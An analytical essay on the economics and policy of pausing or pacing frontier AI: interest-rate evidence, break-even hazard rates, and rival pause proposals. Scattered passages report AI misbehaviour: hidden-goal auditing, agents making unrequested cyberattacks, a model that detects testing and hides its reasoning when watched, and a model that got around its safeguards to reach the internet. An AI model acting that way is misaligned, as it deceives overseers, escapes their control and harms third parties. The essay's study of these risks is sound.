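Another 2025 experiment tested more directly whether auditors can detect hidden goals. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. This is evidence that auditors can catch some misaligned systems, but the teams knew there was something to look for, and the model wasn't smarter than they were.

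Growiec and Prettner doubt that training on human feedback, which reduces unwanted outputs in today's language models, will work for AI that outperforms people at everything. They add that alignment would have to succeed on the first critical try. Hubinger wrote in a post that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Gan cites Amodei's view that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can use.

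METR's finding makes it more important to know how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research. If AI doubles the speed of capability research and leaves safety research unchanged, each year of safety work has to keep up with two years' worth of new capabilities. If it speeds up both equally, safety research keeps up as well as it did before, though in less calendar time. No published measurement distinguishes between these cases.

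### What long-term interest rates could reveal

Bond markets might contain better forecasts, since investors lose money when they are wrong. In the standard theory, the long-term real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

r = ρ + γ × g + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and δ is the hazard rate of extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save for the future, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. With ρ at 1 percent and γ = 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, while certain growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent.

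In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, whether aligned or not, within 30 years.

The test can show that investors are not confident of explosive growth or extinction, but it is poor at ruling out that they give either one a modest probability. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that growth will be 10 percent a year for the next 30 years, and that otherwise it will be 2 percent. In the same example, this raises the rate on a 30-year bond only from 3 to 3.3 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction before the bond matures raises it by about the same amount. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates that much, and nobody could tell from the rate alone whether investors expected explosive growth or extinction. If investors gave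 explosive growth a 50 percent chance, the rate would be about 5 percent, which would be much easier to detect.

Investors may also be wrong, or may never have thought seriously about extinction. Those who expect it can't collect on a correct bet after everyone is dead, so they profit only if other investors become frightened first. AI could also make people save more, which pushes interest rates down. A worker might save because she expects to lose her job, or because she wants to own shares before wages collapse.

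Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, that would mean investors expected less growth or had become less worried about extreme outcomes, including extinction. This is some evidence against the view that investors expected explosive growth, but there were too few releases to settle much.

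### When Jones's advice changes from go to stop

Jones's rule for switching off a risky AI, v(c*) = g/δ, shows how much the disagreements matter. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, the planner should start running the AI only if the hazard rate is below g/6, whatever the curvature of utility. The last column below uses the version with 2 percent ordinary growth, a 4 percent discount rate and logarithmic utility:

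| Growth with AI | Break-even hazard per year | Equivalent risk over ten years | Break-even hazard if growth is 2% without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 5% | 39% | 4.3% |

Ordinary growth matters most in the first row, where AI adds only one percentage point. If the gain were as small as Acemoglu's estimate, the break-even hazard in the basic rule would be about 0.01 percent a year.

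The same rule can be turned round to find how much growth would justify each estimate of the danger:

| Estimate of the danger | Hazard per year | Growth needed to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts median, spread over a century | 0.11% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress, to 2050 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Hubinger's lower limit, 10% in a decade | 1.05% | 6.3% |
| Irving's 50%, if spread over ten years | 6.9% | 42% |
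| AI Impacts median, all within 18 months | 7% | 42% |
| AI Futures Project, 75% in 18 months | 92% | 555% |

At 10 percent growth, Jones's planner goes ahead in the first three rows but not in the others. The second row overstates the danger for this planner, because that survey's definition of catastrophe includes events that kill only a tenth of humanity. No growth forecast comes close to the figure in the last row.

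But the rule assumes that the hazard lasts as long as the AI runs. If the danger ends after an 18-month takeoff, Jones's cutoffs for a one-time risk are the better comparison. At γ = 2, a 75 percent risk is still far too high, even with large medical gains. A 10 percent risk is too high if AI brings only 10 percent growth, because the cutoff is then 4.9 percent, but it is acceptable if AI also halves mortality.

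## What a pause would buy and cost in practice

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. By December there were three competing proposals: slow down without stopping, stop soon and negotiate with China, or stop until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

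### The three proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should keep training models but slow down enough to align each one, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capabilities, would greatly reduce the danger.

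On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules on the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build better ones. He still rejects stopping because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The best argument for his approach is that most of it doesn't need China's consent. The United States can use part of its lead to work on safety while researchers study current models, which he calls a gold mine of insight.

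The AI Futures Project thinks safety will take longer than that lead allows. Lifland (2026) replied for the group a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

The AI Futures Project describes such a deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China track down existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and in the mid-2030s they hold it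 at the level of the best human minds. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment under guard, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Like Bostrom's planner, the two countries do much of their waiting once they have AIs that can help with the research. The group hopes these AIs will still be weak enough to confine.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt with no fixed end. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept using current, safe AI. The strongest reason to set no end date is that alignment may depend on a discovery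 nobody can schedule, so a fixed date such as 2040 could arrive with the danger unchanged.

### How many months each measure adds

Lifland's group has a model of AI progress that gives rough estimates of how much time different measures would buy. The estimates for waiting periods assume that every leading model improvement has to wait, starting in January 2027 for the longer period:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
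|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before new models help with AI research | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research | About a year |
| Plan A | About ten years |

Delaying pretraining, the first stage of training a new model, has little effect if the company's other research continues, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use it to set up a more durable agreement. All these figures are medians or rough estimates with wide uncertainty,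 but the gap between days and years is too large for the details of the model to explain.

### Years of safety work and months of lead

Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time. Lifland says that making the risk very small will take many years. He doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Neither he nor Amodei has a measurement that would settle the question.

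The two sides disagree much less about how far the United States leads China. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most in the usual case. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated it at 4 to 8 months in *How to pace the US frontier*, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If a year of work is enough, the United States can act alone. If the work takes a decade, no plausible American lead is long enough, and the United States has to choose between a deal with China and a large remaining risk.

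ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that Chinese models trail by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from American ones. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by pacing, but probably not all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. At that ratio, a 15 percent cap would still leave American companies with 1.35 times as much computing power for capability research as China has for all purposes. But several American companies would share it, and Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its chips while the United States can't.

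### Can existing models supply the growth?

Supporters of a pause often say little would be lost because people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Semafor's *View* claims that current capabilities could bring years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Neither gives an estimate. As of October 2025, Jones saw no acceleration in national income.

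The projected gains are far larger under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the economy would roughly double every year during the slowdown. But that growth would come from AIs as capable as the best human minds, and no such AIs exist yet, so it isn't evidence that a halt at today's level would do little economic harm. Under Plan S, people would have to make do with current models, perhaps for decades.

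Suppose, in Jones's formula for a one-time gamble, that γ is 2, launching today carries a 10 percent extinction risk, and a successful launch brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality. A one-year pause is then worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 9.5 percent, and a ten-year pause if it brings the risk below about 5.1 percent. If existing models raised growth from 2 to 5 percent during the ten years, the ten-year threshold would rise only to 5.8 percent. If they instead provided half of the fall in mortality, it would rise to 7.6 percent. Under these assumptions, the loss from a long pause depends more on what existing AI can do for medicine than on what it can do for GDP.

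### Five ways a pause can misfire

A pause can come too early. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume from a worse position. Lifland and colleagues accept that a month of delay is worth more late in development, when the danger is greater and better AIs can help with safety work. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to begin immediately.

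There are also reasons not to wait for the ideal moment. By the time everyone agrees that AI has automated software engineering, it may have passed more dangerous milestones, and the government may have changed its mind. In Gan's simulation, a pause works best at the very start of the takeoff period. The case for waiting was strong in 2023 but is much weaker now that current models can deceive their testers and break into other companies' computers.

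Development could also move elsewhere. The Center for American Progress (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September "We can't pause," because the Chinese won't. The usual reply is that Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk calls this copying "drafting," after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. The gap would therefore close more slowly than the American slowdown alone would suggest, but the slowdown couldn't hold China back indefinitely, because China can also do its own research.

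A ban on commercial development might push the work into military programmes, which outsiders would find harder to inspect. Plan A assumes this will happen, and that each side may hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a small project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is reassuring only if inspectors find the other 98.5 percent. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and until then, Lifland and colleagues say, a joint pause might require both countries to switch off most of their AI chips.

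Hardware can accumulate during a pause in software research. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, a laboratory that pauses for two years restarts with 16 times as much. Progress could then be much faster than before the pause, leaving researchers less time at each new level of capability. Lifland and colleagues compare the unused chips to dry tinder. Under Plan A, each side would threaten to destroy computing power if the deal breaks down, a risky arrangement that has to deter both sides during a crisis. The problem is smaller if the pause is domestic and lasts a year or less, or if companies return to capability research gradually, with a cap on its share of computing power.

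Investors could lose confidence as well. They fund data centres partly because they expect better models, so a long halt could also reduce funding for safety research and useful products. The damage depends on what companies do with the idle chips. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company would have more to sell, though its models would age. When Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, its shares rose 15.9 percent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This suggests that investors don't mind a six-week delay, but it is little evidence of how they would react to one of several years.

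Lastly, a temporary halt could become permanent. Without agreement on what counts as safe, opponents of AI can always ask for one more year. Alexander writes that stopping technological progress has a terrible record, including preventable poverty and societies trapped in pessimism. He also thinks that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would eventually outweigh the remaining danger from AI.

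Plan A tries to avoid this by giving the two countries a programme to finish within a decade or two. It is more concerned that the deal will collapse before the work is done. Alexander points to the American–Russian arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. If an agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. The risk of collapse is a serious problem for Plan S, unless the halt also dismantles enough hardware to make a new race slow to start.

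### The laboratories' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. These pauses were short and partial, and the companies alone decided when to end them.

Before it released its model Astra, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The tests showed that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The pause gave people time to look for evidence of safety, but OpenAI had not committed to waiting until they found it.

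In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had a "real competitive cost", but doesn't say how long it lasted or what ended it.

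Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety progress falls short. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

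These episodes are good evidence that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks and find useful things to do. They can't show how rivals would respond to a year-long pause, or whether the risk of extinction fell. The count of 18,000 repaired security flaws measures effort, and nobody knows how many of those flaws would have mattered in a catastrophe.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic first asked for a coordinated pause in June, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The share sale raised $81 billion in November. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics saw a business strategy in such warnings, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) remarks on the timing of the request. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally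 Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

The suspicion has some basis. A rule that slows everyone at the frontier also protects whoever is ahead, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Amodei's plan also includes tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold China back whether or not they improved safety. But waiting periods and caps would bind the leaders most, and a company that wanted only publicity wouldn't need to let outside evaluators in. The best test of a company's sincerity is what it gives up before anyone forces it to. By that test, Anthropic's record is mixed, because its 14-day wait is real but much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone.

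Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that AI companies could restrain themselves even if they wanted to. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. This is an argument for binding rules, but Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the harm, especially if the government regulates badly. They find good evidence that AI research is heading towards full automation, but less evidence on how much this would speed up progress or whether it would be dangerous. They would first define the level of automation that poses severe risks, and shift resources away from the riskiest research only if companies crossed it.

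The risk that officials will misuse their power also affects the choice of rule. Lifland and colleagues once described a limit on each company's assessed risk as probably the ideal system, but warned that officials could use the assessments to punish a company they disliked. A fixed limit on computing power is cruder but harder to abuse. By December Lifland preferred limits on computing power for now, while Amodei wanted the government to block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

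### When to stop and when to start again

Almost everyone in this debate has named some condition for stopping. In June, Fortune (2026) reports, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms. The conditions for resuming are vaguer:

| Who | When to stop or hold back | When to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When comparable laboratories also stop, or if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely | For its current delay, when it is satisfied with its safety progress |
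| OpenAI | At successive capability thresholds | When a developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards |
| AI Futures Project | As soon as possible | When people know with high confidence how to build dangerous AIs safely, or earlier if talks fail and China races regardless |
| Scher and colleagues | When the agreement takes effect | When AI development can proceed without risks such as extinction |

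Anthropic's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is the hardest to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. If so, his main objection to a pause is that China would go ahead alone; if not, he must think the benefits outweigh the risk even without a race.

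OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and by other tests. Developers would pass the first threshold by showing that people could still monitor their models. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold lies, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it without permission.

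The AI Futures Project is the only one of the four to have put a number on acceptable risk. Its August proposal uses an example limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The organization acknowledges that this is enormously high and adopts it only because the United States, acting alone, might not be able to keep the risk much lower. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, it would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down in the meantime.
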